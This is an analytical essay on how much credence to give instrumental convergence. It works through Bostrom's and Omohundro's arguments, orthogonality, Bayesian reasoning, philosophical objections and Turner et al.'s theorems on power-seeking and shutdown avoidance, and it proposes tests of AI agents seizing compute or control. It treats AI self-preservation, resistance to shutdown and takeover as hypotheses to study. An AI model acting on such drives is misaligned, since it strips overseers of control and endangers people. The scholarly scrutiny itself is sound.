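# How confident to be in theoretical claims about advanced AI when their mechanisms are only partly understood

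## What the question is and the concepts it needs

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. It is the usual reason given in discussions of AI risk for expecting very capable AI systems to seek power and resist shutdown. The thesis took shape around 2008, when no one had an AI system on which to test it seriously. It matters most for systems capable enough to take power from people and keep it, and these still do not exist.

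The argument for it is that an agent will usually do better at whatever it is trying to do if it keeps running and has more resources, and that a capable enough agent will work this out and act on it. The argument includes nothing about neural networks, or how a trained one would come to behave this way. Developers choose the procedure that trains a network, but nobody writes the computations that the network ends up performing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to work out those computations after training. It reports that most current methods trace what produces a single token (a word or piece of a word), and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to trace. A plan to avoid shutdown would be spread over a great many tokens, so current methods would have difficulty tracing it.

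The question is how confident to be in a claim that has a simple argument behind it but whose mechanism is only partly understood. In their review *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) advise readers to treat such arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof. That is sensible advice, but it leaves open how plausible the claim is, and people deciding what to build or regulate need a more precise answer.

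### Final goals, instrumental goals and the thesis

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues to help achieve a final goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the first well-known argument that very different AI systems would end up with similar instrumental goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he called these goals "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

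Omohundro's standard example, worked through in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot. The robot has a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, and the number depends only on how many games it wins against good players. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so futures in which it is unplugged get low numbers. The robot picks whichever action has the highest expected utility (the average of those numbers, weighted by probability). It will therefore favour actions that keep it plugged in, as long as they do not reduce its wins too much, even though nobody programmed it to want to survive. The utility function contains no penalty for hurting people, so hurting the person who reaches for the plug counts against an action only if it leads to fewer wins. By the same reasoning, the robot has grounds to acquire computing power and money, since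 it could use both to play better.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the thesis into the form that most later writers discuss. According to Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, there are several things that would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal if it had them, and this holds for many different final goals in many different circumstances. He takes this to imply that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list has five entries:

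- Self-preservation. An agent that is still around later can act later to bring its goal about.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping its present final goals. An agent whose goals have changed will stop working for the old ones.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more information tend to produce better decisions.
- Technological perfection. Better technology yields more of what the agent values from the same inputs.
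- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter, energy and time can serve almost any goal.

Bostrom also gives the everyday example of filing a tax return. People who agree about almost nothing file one every year, and hardly any of them do it for its own sake. They file because failing to would bring trouble that gets in the way of whatever else they care about. Bostrom uses the example partly to correct the word "drive", which misleadingly suggests an urge. Nobody feels an urge to file taxes, and an AI system could protect itself without one if it recognized that doing so would help it achieve its goals.

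The list has more exceptions than summaries of it usually mention. An agent might deliberately change its own final goals, for instance to make a promise that others can trust. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence. An agent that arrives after its competitors have secured all the resources within reach may have nothing left to acquire. Modest goals, however, offer less protection than they seem to. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on gathering resources forever to keep checking that there really are 32, provided that checking had no downside for it and it had nothing more useful to do.

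Omohundro's version is the bolder of the two. He argued that self-improving systems would remove their own inconsistencies, because a system with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing, and so would come to behave like the expected-utility maximizers of economic theory. Bostrom doubts that there is any strong general reason to do this, since an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's own formulation also contains stronger and weaker claims. The difference matters for confidence, because a claim can be true and still of little help in prediction. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis as it applies to power, but thinks it may have limited predictive use, because without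 some knowledge of an agent's final goals we cannot always tell which options would give it more power.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis depends on what he means by "intelligence", which is something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent can have that skill whatever its goal is, so a superintelligent agent could in principle care about nothing except the decimals of pi. Such an agent would be close to a contradiction in terms if "intelligent" meant "wise". Bostrom allows for minor exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

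The argument for catastrophic risk needs the orthogonality thesis as well as instrumental convergence. Suppose orthogonality were false, and any agent clever enough to outmanoeuvre humanity would, because of that cleverness, care about human welfare. Instrumental convergence could still be true, since the agent would have instrumental reasons to survive and gather resources. But it would weigh those reasons against the harm to people, and would probably stop well short of catastrophe. If orthogonality is true, nobody can count on that restraint. The pi-calculating agent could be as capable as any other, and people would matter to it only as a help, a threat or raw material.

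Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept orthogonality for intelligence in Bostrom's sense, but argue that an AI system would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence that includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. They think a system with that ability would seek ethical coherence and might drop an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. The reply seems right, but human examples cannot settle how common it would be for machines to threaten humanity without such reflection.

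Ben Goertzel's objection seems more serious. He argues that the goals of future systems will come from human intentions, training materials and technical limits, so what matters is which goals those systems will have, not which goals are possible. The orthogonality thesis is about possible agents, and Bostrom himself notes that it doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. So the thesis removes one reason for thinking catastrophe very unlikely (the hope that intelligence brings good values with it), but it doesn't establish how likely catastrophe is.

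### Mechanism and partial theory

A mechanism is the parts and activities by which a cause produces its effect. Barez and colleagues use the word more narrowly for neural networks. They mean the arrangement of a network's activations (the numbers passing through it), the units within them that represent things, and the operations on them that together produce a particular behaviour. A full mechanism for shutdown resistance would include both this arrangement and how training builds it.

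A partial theory states a regularity or tendency but leaves some of the mechanism behind it unspecified. Such a theory can still deserve confidence. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed, in 1971, that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins. By 1950 there was little reason to doubt that it worked, because doctors had seen it relieve headaches many times. The early case for instrumental convergence in AI had no comparable record of observations, so confidence in it had to rest almost entirely on the theory.

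The theory is deliberately partial. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, said it made no difference whether a system consisted of neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because they were all subject to the same pressures. If he is right, the theory's conclusions will still hold when architectures change, which is a real strength. But the theory gives no way to work out whether a given training process will produce the tendency, or how strong it will be. Bostrom thinks that even when an agent recognizes its instrumental reasons, one can predict that it will pursue the convergent goals, but not which actions it will take to do so.

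The words "unless explicitly counteracted" make Omohundro's claim even harder to test. If a capable AI system lets people switch it off without resisting, it may never have had a tendency to resist, or its developers may have trained that tendency away. The second explanation is consistent with the claim. Someone who knew the mechanism could tell which had happened. Without that knowledge, apparent counterexamples and apparent confirmations may both be weak evidence.

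### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in a claim is 0.2 thinks it has about a one in five chance of being true. Giving a number is often better than describing the belief in words, even though the number can look falsely precise. Two people who both call a claim "plausible" may have credences of 0.2 and 0.8 and never discover that they disagree.

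Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a credence. It is easiest to use with odds, that is, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

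$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

(To derive this, write out Bayes' theorem for H and again for not-H, then divide one by the other. The overall probability of the evidence appears in both and cancels.)

In an example with invented numbers, someone starts with a credence of 0.2 that a certain kind of AI system tends to resist shutdown, which is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. They run a test in which they would expect to see resistance 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If they see resistance, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, the new odds are 0.75, and the new credence is 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43. If they see none, the ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the credence drops to about 0.11. Weighted by how likely each result was beforehand (28% and 72%), the two possible new credences average exactly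 0.2. This average always equals the starting credence, so anyone who expects the next piece of evidence, on average, to raise their credence should have raised it already.

The strength of evidence for a claim depends on the ratio of how likely the evidence is if the claim is true to how likely it is if the claim is false. The second probability is easy to overlook. Even evidence that the claim predicts very well gives it no support if that evidence was just as likely were the claim false. Arguments work similarly, though their ratios are much harder to estimate. People find persuasive arguments for false claims, so an argument's strength as evidence depends on how much more often arguments that good turn up for true claims than for false ones. The argument for instrumental convergence uses ordinary means-ends reasoning, which works tolerably well for people, and it would be odd if it had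 no bearing on machines that plan. This suggests a ratio above 1, but how far above is much less clear.

### How high a credence is, and how easily it moves

Two people can have the same credence but differ in how much new evidence should change it. Suppose one coin has been tossed 10,000 times and landed heads 5,000 times. A second coin is visibly bent, but nobody has ever tossed it or has any idea which side the bend favours. A reasonable credence that the next toss lands heads is 0.5 for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the credence for the first should rise only to about 0.5005. For the second, someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should now have a credence of 11/12, or about 0.92.

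We can ask both how high a credence is and how easily new evidence would change it. Philosophers often call a credence that resists new evidence resilient. Both high and middling credences can be resilient or fragile. Credence in the modest claim that more resources would help with most goals looks resilient, since it rests on a great deal of experience with other kinds of agents. Credence that trained AI systems will pursue resources in ways that seriously harm people is more like the credence about the bent coin. A good account of how goals form in training could change it a lot, but nobody can say beforehand in which direction, because anyone who could should already have changed their credence. Someone deciding whether to act now or pay for more research first would want to know how resilient a credence is, and a bare figure of 0.5 doesn't show that.

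To assess such a claim, one can first state it precisely and check what the formal results prove. The next step is to ask whether theories of ideal agents, which always take the action with the highest expected utility, fit trained systems. One can then weigh the missing parts of the mechanism and set a starting credence. The scientific realism debate, which is about whether the best-confirmed scientific theories are approximately true even about things nobody can observe, helps with setting that credence. After that, one can test the claim on present AI systems, combine everything into a probability, and compare that with other people's estimates. The last steps are to report the credence, act on it, and revise it as evidence comes in.

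## Stating the claim precisely

Bostrom's sentence about instrumental convergence contains two claims joined by the word "implying". The first is that having certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", for many goals and many situations. The second is that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Someone could be nearly certain that these things would help an agent and still doubt that many agents are likely to pursue them.

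Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if something would help an agent achieve its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent is likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail. He also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind first would delay the milk.

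Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources at much lower cost than we can. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is assuming something about the agent's desires, which someone who accepts orthogonality shouldn't do. This is only partly convincing, because delay and the risk of failure are costs for almost any goal, and a more capable agent could acquire the same resources with less of both. But it would also be faster at working on its goal directly. Whether it should gather resources first depends on how long the goal will take and how much the resources would speed it up. Gathering them first probably makes sense for a project lasting centuries but not for getting a quart of milk.

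### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad names the two halves of Bostrom's sentence and adds a third, stronger claim, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs:

- Goal Realization: certain things would help achieve a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, permanently disempowers humanity.

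To get from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, one has to add that the agents have goals and choose means to them fairly well, that the pursuit is worth its costs, and that nothing else the agents value outweighs it. Thorstad concentrates on the other things they value. Money serves many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might bend these scruples occasionally, but he wouldn't throw them aside for a large gain. (By supposing that he could get away with it, he sets aside the fear of prison, so only his values are holding him back.)

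Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about how far an agent will go in pursuing a goal. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, which is a harmless way to pursue money. Far fewer people pursue it in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because they would expect to fail, but also because most people don't find world domination appealing.

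A defender of the thesis can reply that an agent without these competing values, such as Bostrom's pi-calculating agent, has no such restraint. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* quotes a passage in which Bostrom allows that this agent might cooperate with people as long as this was the best way to get more decimals. But Bostrom says its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to get more of them by destroying humanity. I think the reply is correct about that agent, but it narrows the claim from a wide range of intelligent agents to those that put little or no weight on people. We then need to know how likely developers are to build such agents, and we can't work that out from instrumental convergence.

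An agent could also have some concern for people and still be dangerous. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would technically be misaligned, so misalignment has to be much worse than this to support the argument. He describes two forms this could take. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent treats human disempowerment as far less bad than it is. In rapid swamping, the agent values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of success outweighs how bad it considers disempowering people to be.

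Rapid swamping can happen even to an agent that seems to have a strong scruple against disempowering humans. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to each scientific problem it solves and −1,000,000 to human disempowerment. If it simply adds up these values, it would refuse to take over when doing so would let it solve 10,000 more problems, but it would take over to solve 2 million more, because it would come out 1 million ahead. An agent that cared less and less about each further problem, or that treated disempowerment as forbidden whatever the gain, might never take over.

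Thorstad doubts that misalignment will be this severe. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he describes as far from the best, what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI would follow a badly worded instruction to the letter. It is much weaker evidence about how much those moral reasons would influence a far more capable agent's actions, since a system can state a reason correctly and still act against it.

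The argument for catastrophe may not need a claim as broad as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. One agent that tried to disempower humanity and was able to do it would be enough. If 1,000 agents able to do this each independently had a 0.1% chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real agents wouldn't be independent, because copies of one model would tend to behave alike, and this would lower the figure. Still, someone could reject Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and remain quite worried, but they would need an argument about the rare agents that would try, rather than about agents in general.

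Each added claim lowers the credence the whole chain deserves. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.95 in Goal Realization, 0.6 in Goal Pursuit if Goal Realization is true, and 0.1 in Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if both are true. Their credence in all three together should be 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.1, or about 0.06. These numbers are illustrative, but someone with credences like these would be badly wrong to treat their 0.95 as confidence in Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

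### What it means to promote a goal

Even Goal Realization is somewhat imprecise. An increase in the chances of achieving a goal has to be measured against some baseline, and Bostrom's sentence doesn't give one. Sharadin argues that the thesis therefore needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two main kinds of account in the philosophical literature supports the frightening conclusion.

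On the more natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more probable than some baseline. But it's surprisingly hard to find a baseline that works. One candidate is the probability just before the agent acts. Sharadin tests it on an academic, Artie, who wants tenure and has three options:

| Artie's plan | Chance that he adopts it | Chance of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
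| Publish regularly | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Publish sporadically | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Never publish | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Before he chooses, his chance of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.911. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 0.75. Measured against this baseline, sporadic publication works against tenure, which is absurd, because it gives him a far better chance than not publishing.

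Sharadin's solution is to make promotion contrastive, so that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with another action. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

Sharadin then applies this to the claim that acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal. This is plausibly true compared with acquiring no resources, but it is worrying only if agents will often have to choose between those two options. Sharadin compares it to the claim that a man called Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, which is much less alarming if it means "rather than cooking and eating poison". The claim would be dangerous if the comparison were with acquiring moderate resources, but Sharadin says it is then false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is just as likely to succeed with $1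 as with $1 million, and someone who wants to be middle class would do worse with extreme wealth.

Bostrom's example of an agent that made 32 paperclips and kept checking them suggests that extreme resources may promote more goals than Sharadin allows, if any increase in probability counts. There is nearly always some small chance that a goal has not been achieved, or won't be, and more resources can often reduce it. The gum, for example, might have gone up to $1.50. But then the reason to acquire extreme resources could be extremely weak. Sharadin thinks such reasons usually are, although his argument doesn't depend on it. An agent with nothing better to do might still act on a very weak reason, but an agent would rarely do so if it cared about anything that pursuing those resources would damage.

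Goals with no natural stopping point, such as calculating as many decimals of pi as possible, are harder for Sharadin. His first answer is that nobody has shown that most superintelligent agents would have such goals. His second is that, even for these goals, having more resources is different from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, and trying to take extreme levels of resources can fail in worse ways than trying to take moderate levels. The first answer is stronger. The second depends on how likely the attempt is to fail, so it would be much weaker for an agent capable enough to be confident of success, which is the kind people worry about most.

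Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match the goal more closely. On that account, extra resources promote a goal only if the goal itself involves having them. This seems too narrow, since gathering materials is an ordinary way of working towards something. As he notes, its defenders usually combine it with a probabilistic account, which brings back the question of what to compare the action with.

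### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

A different objection applies only to goal-content integrity, the entry on Bostrom's list about keeping one's present final goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that a rational agent need not keep its present final goals. They distinguish means-rationality, choosing suitable means to the ends one has, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence is about means-rationality, and an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by dropping a goal, because by the time the goal goes unachieved, the agent no longer has it.

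A critic on the forum LessWrong replied with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal, and she knows that the wall will then never be blue. Southan and colleagues would say that leaving the button alone isn't instrumentally irrational, because she is painting on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second. The critic answers that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and keeping the goal is a necessary means to that.

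The paper has an answer to this kind of objection, which is that an agent can't have failed at a goal by abandoning it while it still has that goal. The critic points out that means-irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, and one can do that before any failure occurs. I think the critic is right about Marian. Whether an AI system would be like her depends on how it evaluates the future. Another participant in the discussion described two kinds of agent, which maximize different quantities:

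$$E\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad E\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

E is the expected value, s_t is the state of the world at time t, V_{t₀} is the value function the agent has now, and V_t is the one it will have at time t. The first kind of agent judges the whole future by its present values, so it will normally protect them. The second kind judges each moment by the values it will have then, so, as the participant noted, it would want to give itself very easy goals immediately if it could.

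Southan replied that the argument isn't about any particular utility function and doesn't predict what an agent will do. Southan agreed that keeping a goal normally makes achieving it more likely. For goal preservation, then, Southan accepts Goal Realization and denies only that Goal Pursuit follows from instrumental rationality alone. (Gallow's formal results, on his own assumptions about rational choice, do include a bias towards keeping one's desires.) Southan found it plausible that AI systems might protect their goals for other reasons, for example because people do and developers may build systems that resemble people in this respect. But that argument needs assumptions about the systems, whereas the thesis was meant to hold even for a completely alien mind. Even if Southan and colleagues are right, the rest of Bostrom's list could still be correct, because an agent that didn't mind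 losing its goals might still gather resources to pursue them while it had them.

### A checklist for vague claims

In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive advanced AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne summarize one of their challenges as the claim that instrumental convergence suggests that "AIs will seek power and self-preservation". The quoted words are fine as a one-line summary of a longer argument, but it would be hard to put a credence on them because people could agree with them and still expect very different things to happen.

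The word "power" is already a problem. Gallow notes that if it means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then power is useful by definition, but so are cost-free birthday candles. If it means having more options, it isn't always useful, since a longer menu takes longer to choose from. After settling what the agents are supposed to seek, we can ask five further questions:

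- Which agents? The claim might cover every possible agent, the ones developers are likely to build, or only language models trained in a certain way.
- Which situations? This includes what else the agent could do instead, as Sharadin's argument requires, and whether it could get what it was after.
- What degree? Asking for a larger computing budget and seizing a power station are both ways of seeking resources.
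- How likely? Gallow counts an act as convergent, in a deliberately weak sense, if an agent choosing among n acts has a better than 1/n chance of picking it. With ten options, a chance of 11% would qualify, though the agent would do something else 89% of the time.
- By when? Without a date, nobody ever has to admit that the claim was wrong.

The answer to the fourth question is easy to confuse with one's credence in the claim. One person might be 90% confident that agents will seek extra resources in 1% of cases, and another 1% confident that they will do so in 90% of cases. Both would expect about the same amount of resource-seeking, but the first would plan for a rare behavior and the second for a small chance of a common one.

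Here are three testable versions of the power-seeking part of "AIs will seek power and self-preservation". Self-preservation would need its own versions. The thresholds and dates are illustrative.

1. By the end of 2027, on at least 80 of 100 varied computer tasks that researchers have chosen in advance, the highest-scoring publicly available AI agent will succeed more often with ten times its usual computing budget than with the usual one.
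2. By the end of 2027, on at least 30 of those 100 tasks, the same agent will try to get more than its usual computing budget in over 10% of runs, although the usual budget is enough and nobody has told it to get more.
3. By the end of 2035, AI agents will exist that outperform human experts at most work done on a computer, and most of them, counting each separately trained model once, will try to take permanent control from people in a realistic simulation that gives them a better than even chance of succeeding.

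The first version tests Goal Realization for one resource, the second tests Goal Pursuit, and the third tests Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The third can use a simulation because Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about what agents would attempt, so an attempt counts even if no real person loses any control. Nobody can run that test until agents this capable exist, but people can already disagree about the result and quantify their disagreement.

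People often defend a claim like the first version and then draw conclusions that need the third. If extra computing power helped with 95 of the 100 tasks, this should hardly change anyone's credence in the third version, because that result is almost equally likely whether or not capable agents would try to take over. Gallow calls one form of this mistake a motte-and-bailey. People say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to get something. When challenged, they can defend this as meaning that the thing would be useful to the system, but they still conclude that the system will pursue it.

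Thorstad calls a related mistake premise shifting. His example is the claim that an AI system pursuing goals that would disempower humanity is likely to resist being shut down. This would be a good answer to someone who says we could switch such a system off. But it assumes the system has such goals, so it can't also be a reason to expect systems to have them.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. Sharadin denies that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme resources. If he's right, one well-known argument for catastrophe fails, and he concludes that this argument gives us no reason to be scared. We might still have other reasons, because developers might build systems with the particular goals for which extreme resources are useful.

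## Checking what the formal results prove

A valid proof shows that if certain assumptions are true, a conclusion is also true. Someone who has checked the proof only needs to ask whether the assumptions are true and whether the conclusion, as stated mathematically, is the claim they cared about.

Proving a formal result often changes a credence less than one might expect. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 that a model's assumptions hold for future AI systems. They think those systems have a 0.8 chance of seeking power if the assumptions hold and a 0.2 chance if they don't, so their overall credence in power-seeking is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Then a mathematician proves that the assumptions guarantee power-seeking. The 0.8 becomes 1, and the overall credence rises to 0.44. These numbers are illustrative, but the change will be similarly small for anyone who already found the informal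 argument fairly convincing, because they already thought the conclusion likely if the assumptions held. A proof may be more useful for making people write down exactly what they had been assuming.

### Power in a Markov decision process

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known formal results on power-seeking in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). Such a process has a finite set of states, a reward for each state, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Future rewards are weighted by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total of discounted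 rewards.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They treat each reward function R as a goal and ask how well an agent starting in state s could do at it, on average over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

V*_R(s,γ) is the total reward an optimal policy collects from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent cannot change it. The fraction in front turns the total into roughly an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

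Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one such number, which is 1/2. An agent in a room with two states can stay in whichever is better, so its power is the average of the larger of two such numbers, which is 2/3.

The definition assumes that the agent would find the best policy for every goal, which gives some odd results. As Turner and colleagues point out, some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

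### What "most reward functions" means

The figures of 1/2 and 2/3 depend on how likely each reward function is. If we knew that an agent wanted only to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore count relabellings to find results that don't depend on choosing one distribution over reward functions.

Take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another, if at least as many of these shuffled versions favour it as favour the other, and this is true whichever reward function we began with. (The same definition works for distributions over reward functions, by shuffling which states get which rewards.)

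Turner and colleagues use this definition in two main theorems:

- States with more options have at least as much power, for most reward functions.
- Actions that keep more options open are at least as likely to be optimal, for most reward functions.

Here, "more options" means that the possible futures after one action include a copy of the possible futures after the other, so that swapping pairs of states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. The theorem about optimal actions also requires that the agent can't reach the states that follow either action by some other route.

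The proof is easiest to follow as a vote among reward functions, which is how Turner and colleagues describe it. Suppose a reward function makes it best to go left, into the smaller region. If we swap the rewards of the states on the left with those of their matching states on the right, everything that made left attractive is now on the right, so the new reward function makes it best to go right. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so each vote for left can be paired with its own vote for right, and left can never get more votes than right.

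"Most" is weaker than it sounds because options can tie. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one end state, or enter a large room with ten end states or a small room with two. It finds one of the thirteen end states worthless and the other twelve equally good. In twelve of the thirteen ways of placing the worthless state, switching off is as good as anything else. The large room is better than switching off only when being off is the worthless state. Ties don't count, so the large room is still better in "most" cases, because it is better in one and worse in none.

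### From options to shutdown

The two theorems need exact symmetries that few environments have. Turner and colleagues get results for a wider range of environments by considering an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so the states it passes through before settling into its long-run behavior don't matter. They prove that, for any given state, most reward functions won't lead such an agent to stay there forever if it could stay in others.

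This applies to any single resting place. A robot of this kind will tend not to idle forever on one particular spot in the middle of a room, because there are many other spots. Shutdown is special only because the robot can't leave it, so the robot has to avoid it altogether, whereas it can cross the middle of the room on its way to somewhere better. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player about to meet a ghost can reach thousands of long-run patterns by staying alive, but only the "game over" screen by dying. Staying alive is optimal for most ways of assigning rewards, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

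Even in the model, actions that lead to more power aren't always optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with power 2/3. If rewards are random, going north is still optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals. Anyone applying the theorems to a real decision therefore has to check that the decision has the structure they require, which is roughly a choice between paths where taking one closes off the other. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

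"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" states that its results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". Learned policies are rarely optimal, and most real tasks hide part of the environment from the agent. Whether real systems resemble optimal agents is a large, separate question, but even for optimal agents there are difficulties with how the proofs count reward functions.

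### Dreamland

The example of the off switch and the two rooms shows how strong the tendency might be. Suppose the agent cares only about which of the thirteen end states it finishes in, and each state's utility is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best. The best one lies behind the off switch with probability 1/13 (about 8%), in the small room with probability 2/13 (15%), and in the large room with probability 10/13 (77%), so an optimal agent with unknown goals would very likely avoid switching off.

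Thorstad objects to this kind of reasoning by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so Turner and colleagues' own theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. With 100 states in Dreamland, the probability that the best end state is there is 100/112, or about 89%.

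Someone who accepts this result has an easy solution to the problem, since we could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Someone who rejects it will probably say that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally because they are so similar. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but he points out that it gives up the method of counting states. If 100 dull states are worth no more to the agent than one, the fact that shutdown is only one state isn't a good reason to expect the agent to avoid it.

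The difficulty goes beyond shutdown. If the agent saw no difference between the ten states of the large room, they would have one utility between them, and there would be only four independent utilities left:

| Option | All 13 states valued separately | Shutdown replaced by 100 separately valued states | The large room's ten states valued alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off (or enter Dreamland) | 1/13 | 100/112 | 1/4 |
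| Small room | 2/13 | 2/112 | 1/2 |
| Large room | 10/13 | 10/112 | 1/4 |

The physical setup is the same in every column of probabilities. Only the agent's way of telling outcomes apart changes from the first column to the last, and that change is enough to make the small room the most likely option.

A defender of the theorems can fairly object that Dreamland is contrived. Money, energy and freedom of movement let an agent bring about outcomes that differ in ways many agents would care about, whereas Thorstad designed the states in Dreamland to differ in ways hardly any agent would. This seems right, and it is probably why Dreamland weakens the informal argument for instrumental convergence less than it weakens the counting argument. But this defense relies on a view about what agents are likely to care about, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed not to need one.

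### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not disempowering humanity. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues do conjecture that optimal policies for agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. They don't prove this, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others.

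It isn't obvious how to prove this. An agent might take resources from people to gain more options, but a world without people could also leave it with fewer options, since it would have nobody to make deals with. And under the formula's definition, an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to save them.

Tarsney gives an example in which power isn't scarce. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that if anyone suggested different toppings, the rest would agree. Each can bring about any outcome, so each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way. That plausibly describes humanity and a badly misaligned AI system, but it is a further assumption that none of Turner and colleagues' theorems includes.

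### Whether relabelled goals are likely goals

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on the shuffled versions that relabelling produces. Those versions matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them instead.

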